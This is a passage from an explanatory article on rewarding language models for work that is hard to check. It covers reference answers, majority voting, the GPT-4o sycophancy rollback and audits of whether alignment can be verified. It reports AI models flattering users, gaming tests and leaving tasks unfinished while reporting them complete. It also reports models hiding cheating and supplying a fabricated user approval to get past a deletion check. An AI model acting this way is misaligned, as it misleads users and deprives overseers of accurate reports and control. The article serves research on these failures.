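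In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger, more trusted judge. One policy reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing benchmark. If both judges share a weakness, answers that exploit it are counted as good, as with the gold model that Gao and colleagues used.

### Reference answers

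Giving a model judge an example of a good answer can remove some of its guesswork. *Tournament Style RL*, a paper presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, proposes a method for tasks such as telling jokes or giving supportive advice. Before training, the developers collect reference answers of varying quality and rank them. A model judge then compares each new answer with every reference, and the reward is the share of comparisons the new answer wins. A joke that beats five of eight references earns 0.625.

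A score keeps the same meaning throughout training because the references stay the same. The Bradley–Terry formula alone does not ensure this, since it measures only differences between answers. In this example, one mistaken verdict also changes the reward by only an eighth. The method outperformed existing ones on four subjective tasks with two models, and people who compared the results without knowing which method produced them also preferred it. Fixed references do not remove a judge's consistent biases, such as a bias towards long answers. Once the policy's answers beat every reference, they all earn a reward of 1, so the references no longer help it improve.

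Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, avoid using a judge during training. Before training, a language model extracts important keywords from a reference answer and writes small programs to check features of its style, such as length and formatting. Ordinary software then computes the reward. It scores the keywords by finding the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both answers and dividing its length by the number of keywords in whichever answer has more. If the reference has "pain, surgery, infection, recovery" and the new answer has "surgery, infection, pain", the longest shared sequence is "surgery, infection" and the score is 2/4. Repeating keywords does not help, because it increases the denominator.

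With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method averaged 31.1 on five benchmarks of open-ended tasks, compared with 28.8 for a reward model and 28.3 for a rubric with a model judge. Imitating ten times as many reference answers gave 30.5, so the method had a small advantage over collecting more examples. A keyword check also cannot distinguish a true sentence from a false one that uses the same words.

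Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) present a method called JEPO in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*. The policy writes its reasoning and then assigns a probability to a reference answer. Reasoning that makes the reference more probable earns a higher reward, so the method doesn't need to compare the policy's own answer with the reference. Another part of the update trains the policy directly to write the reference, as in imitation learning.

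For a question x and a reference answer a*, the aim is to raise the probability of a*, averaged over all the reasoning c that the policy might write. Training needs a quantity that it can estimate from a few samples, and Jensen's inequality provides one:

log (average of π(a* | x, c)) ≥ average of log π(a* | x, c)

Suppose one piece of reasoning gives the reference answer a probability of 0.50 and another gives it 0.02. The log of the average probability is log 0.26, or −1.35, while the average of the two logs is −2.30. The average of the logs can never exceed the log of the average, so raising it still raises a lower bound on the log of the average. A better version of JEPO averages the probabilities of several samples before taking the logarithm, which brings the estimate closer to the true value.

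On mathematics problems with short answers, JEPO did about as well on new problems as reinforcement learning with an answer checker. On a second collection, the checker could not handle at least 40% of the reference answers. JEPO could use all of them, and it did slightly better when a model judge helped to mark the results. On written proofs, JEPO assigned higher probability to new reference proofs than plain imitation did. But Tang and colleagues did not check whether the policy's own proofs were correct, because they were hard to assess even for leading models. JEPO also needed its imitation part for proofs, because progress stalled at a worse level without it.

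Grading against a reference answer can reject good work that uses a different method. A theorem may have several proofs, and rewarding a model for making one of them more probable does not reward the others. Gupta and Joshi note that probability-based rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases. On general questions, however, one such reward separated right answers from wrong ones much better than a rule-based checker did, so it may be useful where answers are short but their wording varies.

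### Checks that only detect errors

Some verifiers can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. A program that fails one of the example tests in a coding competition has a bug, but one that passes them all may still fail the full set. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference with two Qwen models. Every program that failed the example tests also failed the full tests, which included them, but between 20% and 67% of the programs that passed the example tests were wrong. When a language model looked for errors in mathematics answers, about 96% of the answers it rejected were wrong, but it caught only about a tenth of all the wrong answers.

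Their method lowers the probability of rejected answers and does not reward accepted ones. The reduction weakens once an answer is less probable than it was in the original model. The strength of the reduction also depends on the share of the group that passed. If 4 of 16 answers pass, the method lowers the probability of the other 12 at a quarter of full strength. If none pass, it does nothing, because lowering the probability of 16 bad answers gives no indication of what the policy should write instead.

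On five benchmarks in code, logic and mathematics, the smaller model solved an average of 52.9% of problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 48.9% for a model trained with GRPO on the same checks. Its advantage grew with more attempts. But on one programming benchmark, the GRPO model solved 37.2% of problems on a single attempt, compared with 26.9% for the new method, so a user who sees only one answer would be better off with GRPO there. Solving a problem once in 16 attempts is useful only if someone can identify the correct attempt, which again requires a verifier.

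The method also depends on checks rejecting only incorrect outputs. Not all checks meet this condition, since earlier audits found that some unit tests, especially those written by language models, rejected correct programs.

### Trained graders of written proofs

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check directly. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a grader on proofs that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The grader learned to list a proof's faults as well as predict its score. Because it could predict the right score while inventing faults, DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the listed faults were real. DeepSeek then rewarded the model that wrote the proofs for earning a high grade and for assessing its own proof accurately.

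The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It did not translate the problems into Lean, so it avoided the risk of proving the wrong formal statement. However, no kernel checks the grader's verdicts, and a policy may still find faulty arguments that the grader accepts. Expert mathematicians usually agree on whether a short proof is valid, so their scores are a more reliable basis for a learned reward than preferences between essays.

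### The model's own majority answer

Developers can also train a policy without any outside judgement. The policy answers the same question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one receives a reward of 1. Gupta and Joshi report that this method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME competition from 12.9 to 40.2, although that model may have seen those problems before.

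In the study that introduced this method, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the individual rewards were. Suppose a policy answers a question 16 times. Two attempts give 7, one gives the correct answer, 12, and the other 13 all give different wrong numbers. The majority answer is 7, so the two attempts that gave it are wrongly rewarded and the correct attempt wrongly earns nothing. The other 13 attempts correctly earn nothing, so only three of the 16 rewards are wrong.

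We can describe this with Youden's index, J. When the majority is right, every right answer earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0, so J is 1, as with a perfect verifier. When the majority is wrong, right answers earn nothing and J is −m, where m is the share of wrong answers that match the majority. In the example, m is 2/15, so J is only −0.13. At first, training therefore pushes strongly in the right direction on problems where the majority is right, and weakly in the wrong direction on problems like the example.

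The balance then changes, because the policy learns nothing more from an easy problem once all its attempts agree. On the other problems, more and more attempts give the same wrong answer, so m approaches 1 and J approaches −1. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In one study, every reward of this kind eventually caused a collapse on large training sets, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In the worst case that Gupta and Joshi mention, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The analysis above cannot by itself explain a fall that deep, because the policy must also have started failing problems that most of its attempts once got right.

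Average accuracy can hide the damage from training on majority answers. Three models trained this way lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it for only 0.7%, while their accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose. They became more consistent on problems they could already solve and stopped finding occasional correct answers to the rest.

A policy that grades its own work has the same weakness. When Dash and colleagues used one model as both policy and judge, it learned to approve nearly everything, and its IFEval accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. To prevent this, they kept training the judge on examples with known verdicts and penalised it for approving too much.

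A little outside verification can also keep majority voting from failing. In one method, the majority answer counts only if a system can translate it into Lean and prove it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when it trained on the true answers. About 15% of the answers that passed this check were wrong, probably in part because of faulty translations. In another study, supplying correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Even a tool whose approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time helped when it adjusted the weight of each vote, although using it to discard votes did harm.

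These fixes all worked on problems with definite answers. Letters of condolence are rarely identical, so a set of them has no obvious majority to count, and Lean cannot check them.

### Transfer from checkable tasks

Developers would need fewer substitutes for verifiers if training on checkable tasks also improved a model's judgement on other tasks. According to Bowkis and colleagues, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a February 2026 interview that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly verifiable tasks will also make models better at other tasks, including those that people find hard to judge. Current models' skill at writing seems to support his argument.

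Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is fuzzy but easy to supervise. People can usually recognise a good letter even if they cannot define one, and developers have trained models directly on such judgements. Bowkis and colleagues therefore think this training explains the models' writing skill better than transfer from mathematics or code does. On tasks where human judgement is unreliable, the same training would also teach the model to repeat people's mistakes.

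Experiments have found some transfer between similar problems. When Tang and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check, it also improved on problems whose answers the program could not check, though both sets came from the same collection. In the programming experiments by Xu, He and colleagues, a GRPO-trained model improved on the benchmark it had trained on but did slightly worse, on average, on three others. The weak example tests may have taught it shortcuts, so the result is weaker evidence about transfer from a good verifier.

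Harm from training can also transfer to other subjects. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a small Llama model's score on a test of science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9 after training on mathematics with a faulty checker.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports alignment training experiments on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour to about zero on a test that placed the model itself in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

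Giving advice is different from acting under pressure, so this is better evidence of transfer than a gain on similar mathematics problems. It also shows that a good score on one test can be misleading. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was more pessimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, since Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of only some kinds of training data carried over.

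The separate audits revealed the difference. Bowkis and colleagues argue that for the hardest tasks there may be no trustworthy audit. Their example is a model trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it learns to design better ones. If the existing tests do not measure honesty reliably, the model may learn only to predict their results. To find out whether it had learned more than that, someone would have to recognise a good honesty test, which was the original difficulty. A detailed theory of how training on one task carries over to another would also help, but nobody has one yet.

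### What still ties the reward to the truth

The substitutes differ in where their information about quality comes from, and so in how they fail.

| Substitute | Source of information about quality | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modelling | People's judgement of each part | A part that nobody examines |
| Rubric with a model judge | The criteria and any reference answer behind them | A missing criterion, or credit for an unmet one |
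| Ranked reference answers | The people or models that ranked them | A consistent bias in the judge |
| Probability of a reference answer | The reference itself | Too little reward for a different good answer |
| Checks that only detect errors | The errors they find | Mistakes outside their reach |
| Trained grader of proofs | Experts' scores | Faults that the grader overlooks |
| Majority answer | The policy's existing knowledge | A widely shared mistake |
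| Transfer | The verifier of another task | Skill that does not carry over |

Some of these sources become less reliable as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a model that judged answers without a reference and rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weak models, but only 17% of those from strong ones. A better model's mistakes look more like correct work, and they may fool people as well. A unit test's result doesn't depend on how persuasive the code looks, but the test detects only one kind of error, while a reader might notice a problem that nobody had thought to test for.

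Developers can combine several sources of reward. For the woman with the worn knee, a program could reject advice that includes a drug she is allergic to, and doctors could write a rubric for the medical facts. Neither would establish whether she would rather avoid an operation or be able to kneel in her garden again, so somebody would have to ask her in order to reward that part of the answer.

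## Deployed models on work that is hard to check

Commercial chatbots learn from several rewards at once. When OpenAI trains ChatGPT, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Each reward has a weight that determines how much it counts. In April 2025, OpenAI changed this mix of rewards and had to undo the change within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

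### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had limited flattery.

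Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer wins by 0.75 to 0.63 if the thumbs reward has 10% of the weight, but loses by 0.72 to 0.60 if it has 40%. The order changes at 25%, even though each answer's scores on the two rewards stay the same.

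A thumbs-up is good evidence that a user liked an answer at the time. It may take months to find out whether the answer helped the user, and no program can check it. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such user trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by which answers users prefer, so they are poorly suited to exposing a fault in a reward based on those ratings. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call".

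The company concluded that problems with a model's behaviour should be able to block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the measurements look good. It also began adding tests for flattery to its release process.

OpenAI presented its diagnosis as an early assessment. The same update also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Restoring the old version removed all the changes together, so it could not show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

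### Greenblatt's account of unfinished work

A missing part of a large project is harder to recognise than flattery, even when someone looks for it. In April 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that, in his experience, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often left large or difficult tasks unfinished, reported them as complete and played down problems. They tended to skip the parts where they were most likely to fail and where a program could not easily check the result.

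In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for a slow operation. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. The model's summary described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

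Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. If graders notice a visible failure more reliably than a missing part, training favours leaving a part out without saying so. He calls this tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and doesn't think it reflects a coherent hidden goal or deliberate sabotage.

We can work out how good a grader has to be to prevent this. Suppose a model that attempts the last part of a task succeeds with probability p. Success earns 1 and an obvious failure earns 0.3, so an attempt earns 0.3 + 0.7p on average. A model that skips the part and claims to have finished earns 0 if the grader notices and 1 otherwise. If the grader notices with probability c, skipping pays whenever

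1 − c > 0.3 + 0.7p, or c < 0.7(1 − p)

To remove the advantage of skipping, the grader has to detect at least 42% of omissions if the model would succeed 40% of the time, and 70% if it would never succeed. A program that runs the last part would detect every omission. Under these assumptions, falsely claiming success becomes more advantageous as tasks get harder. This fits the remark by Bowkis and colleagues that such behaviour seems to get worse on harder tasks.

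Greenblatt also had other AI models review the work. This helped, but the write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that a model had achieved something it had not. Runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better to reviewers. Developers who use a model judge to supply rewards face the same risk. Greenblatt estimates that, with instructions and reviews tailored to particular problems, he solved about 80% of one problem and about 50% of a related one.

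He warns that his use of the models was unusual. He often left agents to work alone for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability, and he expects far fewer problems when a programmer works closely with a model on ordinary code. Some people told him that overselling was less of a problem in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He calls several of his interpretations guesses, and he gives examples from his own work rather than an overall failure rate.

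### Measured rates

Developers publish some rates of cheating in system cards, their reports on testing new models. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model receives coding tasks it cannot complete honestly, and the testers count how often it tries to cheat. Bowkis and colleagues cite a rate of 45% for Claude Opus 4.7. Telling the model not to cheat reduced this to 12.5%, according to *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*. That article also gives the rates for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and *Reward Hacking* gives those for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

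| Model | Attempts to cheat by default | With an instruction not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test with only 40 attempts per model. If so, chance could easily explain the gap between 45% and 37.5%, but not the fall from 45% to 12.5%.

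Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. According to OpenAI's system card, the model falsely reported completing the task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 showed no deception on Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour, so the result is evidence of a specific problem with reporting its own failures. Anthropic counted attempts to cheat and Apollo counted false reports, so the 45% and the 29% don't show which company's model is more honest.

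Rates in actual use are much lower. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results. But such counts include only behaviour that reviewers or monitoring software recognise, and both may miss a skipped part of a large task.

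Greenblatt saw such omissions even in a small research project. He asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce the results of a published paper and try some further tests. It often skipped substantial parts of the work, or did less than he had asked, and did not mention this in its report.

A model can also leave an error out of its report. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, describes another case in which he had a model set up some new computers with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the model reported only that the task was done. Greenblatt later noticed that the computers were not set up properly. When he asked about this, he found that the model had already detected the failure.

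### Cheating when a program checks the work

The impossible coding tasks came with tests, so a missing verifier did not cause the cheating on them. METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks than by any other public model it had tested, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. The model exploited faults in the test setup, extracted solutions it was not supposed to see, and tried to hide what it had done. METR estimated the model's time horizon at anywhere from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating attempts, and considered none of these estimates reliable.

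Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, traces one such problem to training tasks in which the model operated a computer. Some of these tasks inadvertently rewarded it for guessing login details, and related reward hacking then appeared in computer tasks outside the training set. Anthropic checked every training task of this type and removed the faulty ones from later runs.

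The same model also got around a check after training. It needed a user's explicit approval to delete some files or jobs, and it supplied a quotation that the user had never written. Anthropic found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. A program can easily confirm that an approval message is present, but the message's presence does not establish who wrote it.

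### How much weak rewards explain

Limited ability, the simplest rival explanation, can explain unfinished work, but it explains a false report only if the model failed to detect the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a test in which the data contain broken measurements and the code handles them badly, for example by counting them as zero. In the most common failure, a model noticed the questionable code but reported the resulting numbers anyway. Anthropic argues that lack of ability explains such omissions less and less as its models improve.

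Greenblatt's exchange about the asynchronous code is weaker evidence on this point. His question may have prompted the model to check its work again, so the correct answer does not prove that the model had detected the omission when it wrote the summary. The instruction that reduced cheating by Opus 4.7 is more informative, because it changed the model's behaviour without further training.

The length of the task may matter too. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, about 200,000 tokens for Opus 4.5 and 1 million for Opus 4.6. Greenblatt often saw Opus 4.5 declare a task finished just before it reached this limit. Opus 4.6 left far fewer tasks badly incomplete, and he thinks the larger limit was the main reason. But it still tended to stop early, at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, so running out of space cannot be the whole explanation. His projects also changed around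 the time Opus 4.6 came out, which makes his comparison of the two models less reliable.

Training may have rewarded finishing early. Greenblatt suggests that developers may have penalised long attempts, or that attempts over the length limit failed automatically. A program can count tokens exactly, so a penalty on length could make a model stop too soon even if a perfect verifier judged the work. This would explain why the model stops, but not why it claims to have finished, since it could instead list what remains.

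Flawed tests could explain both the unfinished work and the false claims. A model that learns to satisfy weak tests on coding tasks may behave the same way on tasks that have no tests, and the login-guessing case shows that such habits can spread at least to similar tasks. If they also spread to tasks without tests, some of the trouble on hard-to-check work would come from faulty verifiers rather than missing ones, and developers could reduce it by repairing their tests. Greenblatt is unsure how much of the problem would remain if developers corrected all the rewards in their current training tasks.

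Correcting one reward can also cause a new problem. In the asynchronous conversion, Opus 4.5 failed to remove all the old functions even when Greenblatt told it to. He believes this was partly because the existing tests used those functions, and he suspects that earlier training had punished changes to tests as a form of cheating.

There is some direct evidence that models attend to how they will be graded. During training, Anthropic asked an early version of Opus 4.8 to add a post to a shop's scheduling tool. The task did not mention grading, but the model's written reasoning listed what "the grader probably checks". Anthropic found that such reasoning seemed to have only modest effects on behaviour.

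To measure the effect of weak rewards, a developer would have to train the same model twice, changing only the grading of the hard-to-check tasks. Mahmoud and colleagues made this kind of comparison with small models, and the weaker judge produced far more unearned credit. No such pair exists among the commercial models described here. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 may differ in their data, size and training methods as well as their rewards, so the rise in false reports from 7% to 29% cannot be attributed to any one of these. Greenblatt's hard-to-check tasks were often larger and more difficult than ordinary coding tasks, so his observations cannot separate those effects either.

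Poor grading is still a plausible cause of the favourable reports in particular. Limited ability, limited space and penalties on length mainly explain why a model fails or stops. A grader that accepts false claims rewards the model for making them, whether the grader is a person, a model judge or an incomplete set of tests.

### Greenblatt's forecasts

Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that, within a year, developers would greatly reduce the behaviour he described, or it would at least stop being one of the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about a 45% chance that it would almost completely disappear. Both forecasts concern tasks about as hard for the new models as his tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and programs are little help.

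Some later measurements are encouraging. In one test, Anthropic gives a model the record of a coding session that went partly wrong and asks it to summarise the work, sometimes adding that it looks like the model did a great job. Opus 4.8 failed to mention important problems 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview. On a measure of dishonest code summaries, Claude Fable 5 scored 4.6% and the older Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.2%, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026). In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it had completed a task.

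These tests are easier than the work Greenblatt described. Anthropic notes that the coding sessions are shorter than many of those in which it sees the problem, and that the model being tested did not produce them. It also says that its automated audit covers very long tasks relatively thinly. A model may summarise a short session honestly and still oversell a project that took it several days. The forecast about tasks on which experts disagree will be the hardest to assess, because the assessors may disagree about whether the work was good.

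## The argument over whether alignment can be checked

Developers usually find out if they have overestimated a model's ability, because its code fails, customers complain, or a competitor's model does better. They may not find out that they have overestimated its alignment, since a model can do good work whenever people examine it and still act against their intentions elsewhere. The shortage of verifiers may therefore hold back alignment more than ability. Researchers disagree about how much more, and the answer affects their plans because a leading proposal for aligning far more capable systems is to have AI agents do the alignment research, which somebody would then have to check.

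### Why no program can check alignment

Suppose a small company asks an AI agent to get customers to pay their bills sooner. A program can compute the average payment delay. The owner also doesn't want the agent to threaten customers, drop the slow payers or change dates in the records, but may never have said so. A program could look for changed dates, but only if somebody had thought of that possibility.

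Serious harm may also be too rare to show up in tests. If the agent does something disastrous in one of every 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of including a single case. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 300,000 tasks, and somebody would still have to recognise the case. At a million tasks a day, users would meet about ten such cases daily. Tests may also miss harm that comes later, such as when an attacker finds a security hole that the agent left in the company's software a year earlier.

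These figures assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does at work, which may be false if it can tell the two apart. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can't safely give a model a real chance to cause serious harm just to see what it does. Developers can simulate that chance, but a model that recognises the simulation may behave better than it otherwise would.

### Leike's case for optimism

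Jan Leike, first author on the 2018 proposal for reward modelling, has defended a more hopeful view in two essays. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), which he wrote while at OpenAI, extends the claim that evaluation is easier than generation from formal problems to ordinary life. Football fans can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and buyers can compare phones they could not build. Employers judge their employees' work in far less time than the work takes.

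Leike's most relevant example is academic research. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. When two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, because most papers are rejected. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. If they accepted a quarter each and agreed 77% of the time, each would still reject about 46% of the papers that the other accepted. The reviews are informative, but a committee's acceptance is weak evidence that a particular paper is good. Leike limits his claim to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

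He also gives counterexamples. People who buy nutritional supplements cannot tell whether they work, and low-quality products are common. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but deciding whether scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. Evaluation may also be much harder when the author wants to deceive. A malicious system that secretly controls the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in a model that a reviewer who doesn't know the trick will miss. Reviewers also cannot run code they suspect is dangerous to test it.

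Leike does not need the principle to hold everywhere, because he only wants to build a model that can speed up alignment research and have people check its work. Such a model need not be fully aligned, and people can discard any work they cannot evaluate. For example, a model might reliably identify a certain number as prime but be unable to give evidence. Reviewers would then reject code that depends on the number being prime, even if the code is correct. This wastes some of the model's ability, but Leike thinks that is tolerable for a research system that doesn't have to compete in a market.

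He expects AI assistance to make checking easier, as in recursive reward modelling. In one experiment he cites, a model's criticisms helped people find 50% more flaws than they found unaided, though the task was not hard. He is much more cautious about transfer from tasks people can check to tasks they cannot. He writes that developers who mainly rely on it are "flying blind", because they cannot know whether it still works.

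### Audits improved, but fuzzy tasks did not

By January 2026, when he published *Alignment is not solved*, Leike was at Anthropic and even more optimistic. He had been nervous early in 2025 because companies had begun to use much more reinforcement learning to train models, and some of those models cheated on tests or lied. He wrote an internal memo about this, which he says "didn't age well".

His main evidence is automated auditing. An auditing model receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the model being tested to misbehave. A separate model then grades the transcript. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. Fairly simple additions to the training data had also cut one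 type of harmful behaviour by agents to essentially zero.

A model that recognises an audit could produce such an improvement without being better aligned. Leike reports that Anthropic found a training dataset that made Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested. After Anthropic removed it, the final model was less aware and less misaligned. If awareness explained the good scores, the model should have looked more misaligned. He concludes that awareness plays a minor part. A harder problem is that Anthropic also uses the audits to decide what to fix, so they are not an independent measure. Leike calls them very imperfect, though the best available.

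*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives a similar account but is less optimistic. More capable models score as better aligned on several measures, but the improvement is too small for the higher stakes that their abilities bring. Three months after Leike's essay, Redwood Research reported that models were overselling unfinished work, which also suggests that the audits had missed something.

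Leike acknowledges that researchers are still working "on easy mode", since they can read and understand what current models produce. He also writes that "we haven't really made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks", although his group spent much of 2025 on them. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the group has reliable labels don't benefit from reasoning, so its methods had little to improve. If he is right, the lack of progress is weak evidence about tasks where reasoning does help, and the group would need labels for those tasks to test its methods on them.

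He doesn't think this has to stop the automation of alignment research. Agents could try many ideas even without good judgement about which are promising, and people could pick out the interesting results and have agents replicate them. He says decisions that depend on research taste take up only a small fraction of his group's time.

### How a safety assessment can go wrong

Bowkis and colleagues think far more of the work involves judgement than this. They use a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from a November 2024 essay on Leike's blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task does not, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, are still easy to supervise, but in hard-to-supervise ones human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, physicists in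 the 19th century widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, despite the lack of evidence for it.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess the next. The agents and their human colleagues estimate the probability that a new model is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, developers release the model, which then helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the estimate could be disastrously wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

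Researchers cannot directly observe whether a future model will misbehave when it matters, so they study proxies. For example, they might give a small model a hidden goal and test whether a detector finds it. They can measure the detector's success rate precisely, but they have to use judgment to decide how much it implies about a far more capable model whose hidden goals nobody planted, and experts could all be wrong in the same direction.

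Training can make such errors harder to find, because rewarding research that convinces people tends to leave the mistakes they overlook. Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce far more research than people can read carefully.

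Even if every paper is sound, somebody has to combine them. Suppose we begin by thinking that a new model is as likely to be scheming as not. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming are 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, so the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave. After seeing the results, we still give a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers tell us nothing. The probability of scheming is then

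0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

which is about 50 times as high. Another hundred papers that take the theory for granted would not bring it below 5%. Agents that share the same training are likely to share assumptions of this kind, and some of those assumptions may be ones that nobody has noticed.

Other sciences have recovered from bad judgement because later experiments exposed it. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led physicists to give up the aether. But in alignment, an overconfident safety assessment might be discovered only after developers had released a dangerous model.

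This is mostly an argument about what could happen. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure whether reviewers miss errors more often in agents' research than in people's, and they say many of the errors current models make are relatively easy to catch. People also share training and assumptions, as physicists' belief in the aether shows. The case that agents will do worse than people is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it on alignment research.

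### Tasks that are unsafe to verify

Charlie Griffin, who contributed to that paper, explains the lack of safe feedback in a separate note, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (April 2026). He describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but the result may not hold for people.

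Griffin lists three possible rewards for an AI system meant to make money: the value of a pretend trading account, the value of a real one, and the value of a whole company. Each is more direct and riskier than the last. Even the riskiest gives a developer some usable feedback, because the developer can lose money and try again. The same kind of feedback can apply to fuzzy tasks. A document about company culture is hard to score, but its effects may eventually show up in profits. Likewise, a good idea for making models more capable eventually raises their benchmark scores.

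The most direct test of an alignment method for a superintelligent system would be to build the system and see whether it causes a catastrophe. The safe alternative is to reward research that looks good to people, which has the weakness that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Griffin argues that feedback on capabilities research is less dangerous to collect. He does not claim that automating this research is safe, since the resulting system may be misaligned.

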